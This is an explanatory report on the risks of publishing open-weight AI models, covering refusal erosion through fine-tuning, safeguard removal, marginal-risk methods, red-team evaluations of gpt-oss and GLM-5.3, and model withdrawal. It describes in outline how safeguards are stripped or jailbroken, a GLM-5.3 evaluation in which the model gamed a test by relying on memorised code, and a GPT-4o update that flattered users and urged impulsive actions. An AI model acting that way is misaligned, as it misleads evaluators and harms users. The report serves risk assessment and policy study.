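Suppose the clinic fine-tunes its downloaded model on thousands of old discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. The training rewards the model for predicting the next word of each letter. Hardly any of the letters contain a refusal, so the training does almost nothing to preserve the model's habit of refusing. Because the same weights contribute to both letter writing and refusing, changes that improve the letters can weaken the refusals.

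Concordia AI and Z.ai cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets eroded the safety training of language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biological weapons quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Models trained on filtered data passed the same test because the articles did not contain the facts they were missing.

The clinic might not notice the damage, since the letters would look better and its staff would rarely ask a dangerous question. If it later let patients use the model, a person in crisis might get an answer that the original model would have refused to give. The clinic would have to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, and many small organisations may not know this. Fine-tuning through a closed model's API can cause the same damage, but the developer can check the result.

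### How one modified copy serves many users

Few people know how to fine-tune a model, but it takes only one of them to remove a safeguard and upload the altered weights. Anyone can then download and run them like any other model. Casper found some 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had altered them to remove safeguards.

A measure of tamper resistance means something different when one person can remove a safeguard and share the modified model. If removal costs $100 and 10,000 people download the result, that is one cent per person. Making removal ten times as expensive would raise that to ten cents. A stronger safeguard can still help if removing it takes data or expertise that very few people have, or if those who have them do not want to share the result.

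Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These models can run on a personal computer. The largest language models need far more expensive machines, so Concordia AI and Z.ai think the risk from modifying them lies mainly with well-resourced groups. However, a group that can afford the machines could also sell access to the altered model, which makes cost a weaker barrier than it appears.

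### Licences, gated downloads and removal from platforms

Measures outside the weights, such as licences, can still affect who obtains a model and what they do with it. A licence restrains only people who respect it or whom the developer can sue. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite research showing that modified versions uploaded by others do not reliably state the original model's restrictions, so people who download those versions may never learn of them.

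A gated download can leak, as LLaMA's did in 2023, so gating is more useful as a temporary stage before release. The developer can let selected researchers test the model through its own servers, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which outside security partners examined first. At this stage, the developer can still change the model or cancel the release.

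Hosting platforms can remove dangerous modified versions of a model, which makes them harder to find, particularly for people who would not search elsewhere. But platforms have trouble identifying these versions. Casper and colleagues note that there are thousands of models with many different designs, and that new ones arrive constantly. Uploaders can easily write misleading descriptions, and testing every upload properly would take a lot of computing power.

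A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a server. Users would then need the server for every calculation, and the developer could refuse them access. But exchanging data with the server for each token slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without seeing its weights, but current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Neither arrangement is an open-weight release in the usual sense, since users cannot run the whole model independently.

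### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks help identify text or images that a model produced. For instance, a program generating text can slightly favour certain words in a pattern that readers can't see but software can detect. A cloud provider can apply this to every answer, but a user who downloads the weights controls the program and can turn the watermark off. Developers can try to train the pattern into the weights instead, though later fine-tuning may remove it.

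Other marks identify the model itself. A developer can train it to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to its weights. If a company later sells access to a suspiciously similar model, the developer can try the secret prompt or, if it can get the weights, look for the pattern. Even when models carry no deliberate mark, researchers can compare their weights to estimate whether one was built from the other.

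Watermarks and tests of descent could help a developer enforce its licence or trace a harmful modified version back to the original. They do not prevent anyone from using the model, and they usually cannot reveal who is using it. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that people can defeat both with some effort, but argue that they still make anonymous misuse harder. Investigators have little to examine if someone runs a private copy and publishes nothing.

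### Which safeguards survive modification

In the table, "modification" includes both deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning.

| Safeguard | Stage | What it can stop | Does it survive modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, records and bans on a server | While a provider runs the model | Misuse through that provider | No; they are not part of the download |
| Filter published with the weights | Deployment | Accidental misuse and careless abuse | No; the user can leave it out |
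| Trained refusals | Post-training | Harmful requests to the unmodified model | Seldom; removal is cheap, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them |
| Filtered training data | Before pretraining | Answers drawn from the model's own knowledge | Better than post-training methods, but not if the attacker has suitable data |
| Suppression during pretraining | Pretraining | The same | Longer than filtering alone in small models; untested in large ones |
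| Unlearning and circuit breaking | Post-training | Answers on selected subjects, sometimes even with the facts in the prompt | Usually for only dozens to hundreds of steps |
| Tamper-resistant training | Mostly post-training | Some attempts to restore removed abilities | Often less well than its inventors report |
| Licence | Release | Forbidden use by people who obey it or whom the developer can sue | The terms may still apply, but often go missing from modified copies |
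| Gated download | Release | Casual access to the first copies | No; recipients can modify and share the weights |
| Removal from a platform | After release | Easy access to known harmful versions | Existing copies remain, and people can upload new versions |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Training or generation | Little directly; they help trace text and models | Sometimes; a determined person can often remove them |

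## Measuring how much risk an open release adds

People can easily remove most safeguards from downloaded weights, so a developer who publishes a model has to assume that somebody will run it without them. How much harm this adds depends on what that person could have done anyway. A poisoner who can find the lethal dose of a painkiller in a textbook gains almost nothing by getting it from a model, while someone who can't program gains far more from a model that can break into computers for him.

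### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between two estimates:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage counts as $1 million. Defenders can use the model too, so marginal risk is negative if the release helps them prevent more harm than attackers cause with it.

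Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, and the analyst has to guess what attackers would have used in the other. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of cyberattack. With invented success rates, the same release looks very different depending on the baseline, which is whatever the analyst compares it with:

| Best tool the attackers have | Success rate | Successful attacks | Extra attacks with the new model |
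|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.0% | 10 | 14 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 1.5% | 15 | 9 |
| Open-weight models already out | 2.2% | 22 | 2 |
| The new open-weight model | 2.4% | 24 | – |

The developer can truthfully claim that its release adds two attacks, and a critic can claim 14, because they use different baselines. The developer compares the release with the best model attackers already have. For a decision about one release, that fits the definition better, because attackers would use that model if the new one weren't released. The critic compares it with web search alone, which measures what AI as a whole has added. That number matters more to a government deciding on rules for all releases.

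The closed-model baseline suits a developer choosing between publishing the weights and selling access through an API. That baseline has to include the risk from people who get past the provider's safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe.

The baseline also changes over time. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on better computer security instead. On that view, a release only brings forward harm that would have happened anyway. This may be right, but it is a forecast, and developers who release models because they believe it make it more likely to come true.

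### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack before they estimate its danger. Their version has six steps, and they used it to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. The last column shows how many studies left a step out altogether.

| Step | What the analyst has to set out | Studies without it |
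|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | 0 of 7 |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | 2 of 7 |
| 3. Existing defences | What already prevents or limits it | 3 of 7 |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to steps 2 and 3 | 4 of 7 |
| 5. Ease of defence | How far new defences could reduce the addition | 1 of 7 |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | 4 of 7 |

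The researchers judged six of the seven studies incomplete, counting steps that a study covered only in part. They add that the studies may still be correct, but that none of those six shows on its own that open models increase the risk. One of them, on biological weapons, found that a language model could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic. It did not establish how much of this people could already find online, so it could not show what the model had added.

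Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. The first was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers and defenders already had automatic tools for this, and defenders could also pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully used an open model to find flaws, and they rated the marginal risk low. They said the rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

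That assessment dates from February 2024, and its assumptions need checking again with each stronger model. In the second case, sexual images of people who had not consented, the paper found considerable marginal risk and no good technical defence.

The method's inventors admit that it does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the method's steps favour neither side.

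Two years later, in a master's project at Tsinghua University titled *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) found that assessments still routinely skipped part of the first step, defining the attacker inconsistently or not at all. Zhang proposes stating in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that doesn't help a state laboratory may help a lone amateur a lot, so a single figure for marginal risk can hide the group of attackers that matters most.

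### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch, but can train a finished one much further. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own methods to further train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

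They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material. They trained another for hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions in which the player must break into a prepared system.

The biology tests compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on the other three tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser. It answered written questions about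 biological threats very well, but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The hacking version improved little. It stayed below o3 on every test, and all the models, including o3, failed completely in simulated networks unless the researchers gave them hints. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

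OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the decision to publish. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards a known threat. The company's safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

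The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, for harm and left the competing open-weight models as they were, a cautious choice that probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and the others. The comparison with o3 is less cautious. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what a determined person might extract from the real one. If o3's safeguards worked well in practice, attackers could get less from it than the researchers assumed, and gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

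Wallace and colleagues also concede that their training data were limited and that several results have margins of error of several percentage points. In addition, OpenAI was judging its own product. Still, few developers had published a test in which they attacked their own weights so thoroughly. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was freely available.

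### The laboratory trial with novices

A language model's high scores on written tests do not show that a beginner using it can carry out the work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models available in mid-2025. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus.

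In the group with language models, 5.2% (four people) completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the group with only the internet. With so few people finishing, the difference is weak evidence either way. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. With the tasks combined, models made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so they may have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

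The trial is better evidence about biological misuse than any written test, because the participants had to handle real equipment. It suggests that the benchmark results for gpt-oss may overstate the danger from novices, who lack skills that are hard to learn from text. It doesn't show how a trained biologist would do, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

The trial also can't show whether publishing weights is dangerous, because its baseline was web search. To isolate the effect of an open release, researchers would have to compare people using a model with the provider's safeguards in place to people using the same model with those safeguards removed. They would also need many more participants, because even a doubling of a one-in-20 success rate is hard to detect in two groups of about 76.

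### GLM-5.3 before and after release

In cybersecurity, researchers can test a model by having it attempt a whole attack in a simulated network, so they don't need a laboratory or novice participants. Several organisations did this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model in controlled environments to find security flaws, and considered it capable enough to need more testing before the weights were released. Only selected security partners had access in the meantime. Z.ai published the weights by the end of August.

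The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* lists Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 on a test of finding flaws as 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 did worse on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, or exploits, where Z.ai reported 54.4% for it and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these scores. Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need such tools as much as large companies do.

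The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI sells no models, but it is part of a government that regards China as its main rival in AI.

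Anthropic's tests followed on 29 September. The company competes with Z.ai for customers and has called for tighter controls on Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the result. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because it could build exploits.

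*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, on ExploitBench's flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Both rates are far below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on a test of the same name, so the two companies can't have been scoring the same thing.

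On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of cases, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 never did. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of cases and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into one working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees.

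Anthropic also got past the safeguards of the unaltered GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. After Anthropic altered the weights, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques used on the unaltered model failed against Claude with its safeguards on, but Anthropic chose both the techniques and the models to compare.

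Irregular, a security research company, ran more realistic simulations in which GLM-5.3 had to choose its own route through a network and recover from mistakes. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

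Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the code with a clean version it has memorized, but a real attacker usually has no clean version because the flaw was there from the start. Closed models showed the same behaviour, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between models.

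The measured increase in risk depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 was clearly better at building exploits than other open-weight models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had put the previous best open-weight model at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which also failed every task in Anthropic's harder set. Four successes in 100 are few, but CAISI and Irregular reached the same ranking by other methods.

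GLM-5.3 added hardly any ability beyond that of Mythos Preview, but this would be reassuring only if criminals could already have used Mythos Preview, and most could not. Anthropic's figures of 50 and 56 therefore measure how capable GLM-5.3 is, but don't measure how much risk its release added.

A third baseline is what security experts can do without any such model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws by other means. This is more reassuring about finding flaws than about building exploits, and it applies more to skilled groups than to people who could not have attempted an attack before. The size of GLM-5.3 also limits who can run it, although a group without the hardware could rent some.

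All these tests took place in simulations. They show that GLM-5.3 can carry out some attacks, but not how many people will try, how often they will succeed against defended systems, or how many flaws defenders will fix with the same model. CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular published their assessments between three weeks and two months after Z.ai released the weights, when it could no longer withdraw them. Z.ai's partners may have learned much of this during the two-week delay, but the public had only the company's own claims to rely on.

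### How small increases add up

Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk of serious cyberattacks by 10% over the previous level. Each developer can say that its own release adds little. After ten releases, however, the risk is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1^10).

The calculation depends on using the previous model as the baseline every time. Nobody can recall published weights, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next developer. A series of releases that each appear to add little risk can therefore put a dangerous model in public hands. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. DeepSeek partly addresses the problem by requiring a safety margin below critical thresholds.

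The multiplication ignores defence. If better security cut the risk by 5% between releases, ten releases would raise it by about 55% instead of 160%. If security cut it by slightly more than 9%, the risk would not rise at all. Not every release adds risk either, because most attackers have no reason to switch to a model weaker than the best one available. The figure of 2.6 is therefore an illustration, and nobody has measured how much each release really adds. It still shows that ten accurate assessments can lead to decisions whose combined result none of the developers would have approved.

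Small increases in risk are also hard to detect. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview succeeded 12% more often than GLM-5.3, but 410 attempts per model were too few to tell whether the difference was real. A developer that looks for a 10% increase with a test of that size will often find no significant change. Each such finding is honest, but ten in a row do not show that the risk has stayed the same.

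It would help if developers compared every new model with a fixed early baseline, such as the best open-weight model of 2024, as well as with the latest model. They could also set in advance a level of ability at which they would not release a model, whatever competitors had already released. But if a competitor's equally capable model is already available, a developer who holds back may give up the benefits of release without preventing the harm. Such a limit works best if it applies to all developers before any of them releases a model that capable.

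### Harm from open image models

The debate over language models mostly concerns harm that researchers expect, whereas much of the harm from image models has already happened. People made sexual images of others without their consent long before modern AI, and Kapoor and colleagues take this as the existing risk. Anyone with skill and patience could make such images with photo-editing software. By 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used an older technique to produce more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women.

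Open image models added risk in two ways. Users can fine-tune them on photographs of a particular person, and once someone shares the altered model, people without any skill can use it, in many cases even on a phone. Providers of closed image models can at least block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues point to several incidents with identifiable victims, some involving minors. They consider it impossible to take the existing models out of circulation.

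The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed. In *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), it counted 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark web forum in a single month. Analysts selected the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 of them broke British law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them. This fits the finding by Casper and colleagues that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making such images.

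Counting images doesn't measure marginal risk, because some of these offenders would otherwise have shared photographs of real abuse or edited pictures by hand. But the older methods were slower and took more skill, and none of them let a stranger produce thousands of new images of a chosen child. Synthetic images can also take up the time of investigators trying to find real children in danger. The evidence for this harm is more direct than for any other harm attributed to open weights.

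This evidence does not transfer easily to biology or hacking. An image model's output does damage without further work by the offender, but someone with a model's answer about a virus still has most of the work to do, as the novices in the laboratory trial found. Hacking lies somewhere in between, because a model connected to the right tools can carry out many of the steps itself.

With image models, some defence is still possible after a release. Websites can stop distributing versions tuned to make sexual images, and social networks can remove the pictures. Kapoor and colleagues favour both measures but acknowledge that private and encrypted channels limit their effect.

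### Why counts of reported misuse mislead

Published cases of misuse do not reliably show whether closed or open-weight language models are more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have published dozens of detailed cases involving their closed models, while comparable reports about local models are rare. Much of this difference exists because providers can search their customers' conversations, while outsiders cannot see what people do with a model on a private computer.

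The number of public reports is the number of cases multiplied by the share that somebody discovers and publishes. Suppose criminals misuse cloud models 1,000 times and 10% of those cases become public, while they misuse local models 2,000 times and only 0.5% become public. That gives 100 reports of cloud misuse and 10 of local misuse. Someone comparing the reports would conclude that cloud misuse is ten times as common, when in this example it is half as common. Nobody can correct the real counts for this difference, because the real shares are unknown.

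Changes in a provider's misuse reports over time are also hard to interpret. If the provider's bans drive criminals to open-weight models, it will report fewer cases and appear to have prevented misuse that has only moved to models it can't monitor.

People who warn about open models face the same gap. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a commentary on Z.ai's earlier model, Saxe argues that criminals could use private copies to run teams of hacking agents. His examples come from Anthropic's reports of attacks carried out with Claude. Those attacks show that the method works with a capable model, but not how often anyone has used it with GLM-5.2. The lack of reports of such attacks with GLM-5.2 is equally weak evidence that there have been none.

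The bias is smaller when a model's output becomes public. The Internet Watch Foundation could count images on a forum without access to anyone's computer, which partly explains why harm from image models is much better documented than harm from language models. But it examined only one forum, and an image does not always show which model made it.

For a fairer count, police and companies that investigate break-ins could take a representative sample of victims' cases and record whether the attacker used AI and, if so, which model. They would find the answer more often for cloud models, because they can ask the provider for records, so even this count would need an "unknown" category. If most cases fell into that category, nobody could yet say which kind of model criminals misuse more.

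## Withdrawal, repair and the months before open models catch up

Developers have to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone can count the misuse that follows, so some will decide wrongly. A developer that kept the model on its own servers can then switch it off or replace it. If it published the weights, it can only stop distributing them and ask others to do the same.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o and Stable Diffusion 1.5

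OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI suspects that several training changes combined to cause this, including a new reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

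By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

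OpenAI's control over the servers had also spread the flaw. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million, and OpenAI rolled the update out in two days. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the standard tests and a small user trial looked good. None of those tests measured flattery. The reversal stopped the bad answers but could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI has not estimated how much harm resulted.

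Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, remained usable after August 2024, when the AI company Runway deleted the Hugging Face page where most people downloaded it. On 30 August a user called dn6 explained that copies saved on people's own computers still worked. Users of programs that looked up the model's settings on the deleted page only had to name another copy.

By 7 September other users had re-uploaded the model under almost the same name. Hugging Face's download counter for this copy was at 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. The counter covers recent downloads, and one program may download the files many times, so these figures don't measure how many people downloaded the model. Another copy, which its uploader ZXC172 describes as archival in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was still online in July 2026.

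Runway's deletion was a weak attempt at withdrawal because Hugging Face left the replacements online. Removing those too would have made the model harder to find, but would not have affected the copies people already had. Even Hedlin (2026), who wants the United States to publish more models, accepts in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a downloaded model has no "kill switch".

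Withdrawing a cloud model has limits too. Competitors keep what they have already learned from its answers through distillation, and anyone who has stolen the weights can still run them.

### How repairs spread

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous advice about combining painkillers with blood thinners, and trains a corrected version. If the model runs in the cloud, the developer installs the corrected version on its servers, and every app that uses the model then gives the better answer.

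Suppose instead that 1,000 clinics have downloaded the weights. Each month, a fifth of the clinics that still use the faulty version install the correction. After three months, 512 clinics still use the faulty version, and after a year 69 do. Clinics that never hear of the correction would keep the number from falling to zero.

Even a clinic that hears of the new model may have good reasons to wait before switching. If it has fine-tuned the old model on its discharge letters, it has to fine-tune the new one too and repeat its safety tests. Fixes to ordinary software are also delayed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that technical teams often test a security fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. It adds that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed.

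Publishing a repair can put users who don't yet have it at greater risk, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model to produce working attacks on the web browser Firefox from fixes that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. A developer that describes a flaw in its downloadable model could similarly help attackers find clinics that still run the old version.

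Such corrections help people who want the model to work properly. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud has no reason to install a version that refuses to help, so corrections do little to prevent misuse once the old weights are public.

Many people use open-weight models through a commercial host, and for them repairs can spread almost as fast as they do for closed cloud models. The host installs the corrected weights once, and all its customers get them. But the host may have dozens of models to maintain and no duty to the developer to update any of them.

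### When a cloud model changes or disappears

Instant updates are a disadvantage for anyone who needs the model to stay the same. The maker of a health app might test a cloud model on 500 questions about drug doses in March. If the provider updates the model in April, the March results are for a model that the app's users no longer have. OpenAI admits that it did not actively announce the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it gave too little detail in the release notes. Many providers let business customers choose a fixed, dated version, but only until the provider retires it.

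Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe this from a customer's point of view in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*. Their company, Hacktron, uses AI models to look for security flaws. They object less to a model that openly refuses such work than to one that quietly gets worse at it, because they can't tell why it got worse. They also report that an older version sometimes does better than its replacement.

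A cloud customer can also lose access to a model. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, then widely regarded as the world's most advanced model, for customers everywhere, including those who had done nothing wrong. The US government had decided to block foreign access to it, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Neither a developer nor a government could have withdrawn a model that those customers had already downloaded.

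In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says one benefit of open weights is that a downloaded model is a dependable base that providers cannot change or retire. A clinic, for example, can test its copy once and rely on the results for as long as it uses the same weights, software and settings.

A model that doesn't change keeps its faults, and its knowledge goes out of date. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, a clinic's model will keep recommending the old maximum until the clinic corrects it.

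Renting an open-weight model from a host gives only part of this stability. The host DeepInfra replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 because few customers were using it. According to DeepInfra's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*, requests for the old model still work but go to a newer one, so customers who changed nothing now get images from a different model. They can still download the original elsewhere.

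### A worked example over 12 months

The value of being able to withdraw a model can be calculated from a few assumed numbers. Suppose a developer must choose between open release and cloud access for the next 12 months. Open release would bring society benefits worth 10 units a month, because people can adapt the model and run it privately, while cloud access would bring 8. If the model turns out to be dangerous, it does 300 units of damage a month for as long as people can get it. The developer would notice after one month and could then withdraw a cloud model, but not an open one.

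| | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 12 × 10 = 120 | 120 − 12 × 300 = −3,480 |
| Cloud access | 12 × 8 = 96 | 8 − 300 = −292 |

Open release is better by 24 if the model is safe and worse by 3,188 if it is dangerous. With p as the probability of danger, the two choices are equally good when

24 × (1 − p) = 3,188 × p

which gives p = 24 / 3,212, or about 0.75%. The developer should publish the weights only if it thinks the chance of danger is lower than that, roughly one in 134.

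All the numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on some of them:

| Changed assumption | Open release is better if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75% |
| The developer takes six months to notice the danger | 1.4% |
| Cloud access brings 5 a month instead of 8 | 1.8% |
| A dangerous model does damage of 30 a month instead of 300 | 9.9% |

The size of the damage matters most, and developers know least about it. The speed of detection matters because cloud access protects people only if somebody notices the danger and acts. If the developer noticed nothing all year, the cloud model would do the same damage as the open one, and open release would be better at any probability.

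The example also leaves out a cloud provider's safeguards, which would probably reduce the damage even before withdrawal and so favour cloud access. In favour of open release, it omits the possibility that defenders learn to limit the damage from an open model to below 300 after a few months.

The developer could also start in the cloud and publish the weights after a month if nothing has gone wrong. A safe model would then bring 8 + 11 × 10 = 118, and a dangerous one −292. Publishing immediately would bring 2 more than this plan if the model is safe and 3,188 less if it is dangerous, so it is better only if the chance of danger is below about 0.06%. Waiting looks so favourable here because the example assumes that one month in the cloud reveals the danger. But safeguards restrict what cloud users can do, so their behaviour may not show what people will do after removing those safeguards.

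Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights resembled this plan. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models best at exploiting security flaws.

### How far behind open models are

The damage that a release adds also depends on how soon an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Analysts usually calculate it as

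lag = D − T

where D is the day the open model's weights came out and T is the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to a general index of ability. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when it equalled a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the best open score was then 93 days old. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind.

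The 93-day figure measures a past delay. On 3 December the best closed model scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to reach 368. If progress slows or a developer stops publishing its best weights, the wait could be much longer than 93 days.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between open and closed models on its own index. Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, found an average gap of about 7 points. By May 2026, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a gap of 8 points. The difference between three and four months may not mean much, because Epoch's plausible range for a single model, Kimi K2.6, runs from 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the gap between open and closed models.

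A model can be only slightly behind overall but far behind at hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But when British and American government testers had models turn flaws in Chrome into attacks, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

To compare cyber capabilities, UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute trusts the short-task result more because it had few simulated networks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured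 through most of 2025, but it warned against using the new figure to predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. A month later, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) placed it further back on Epoch's cyber index.

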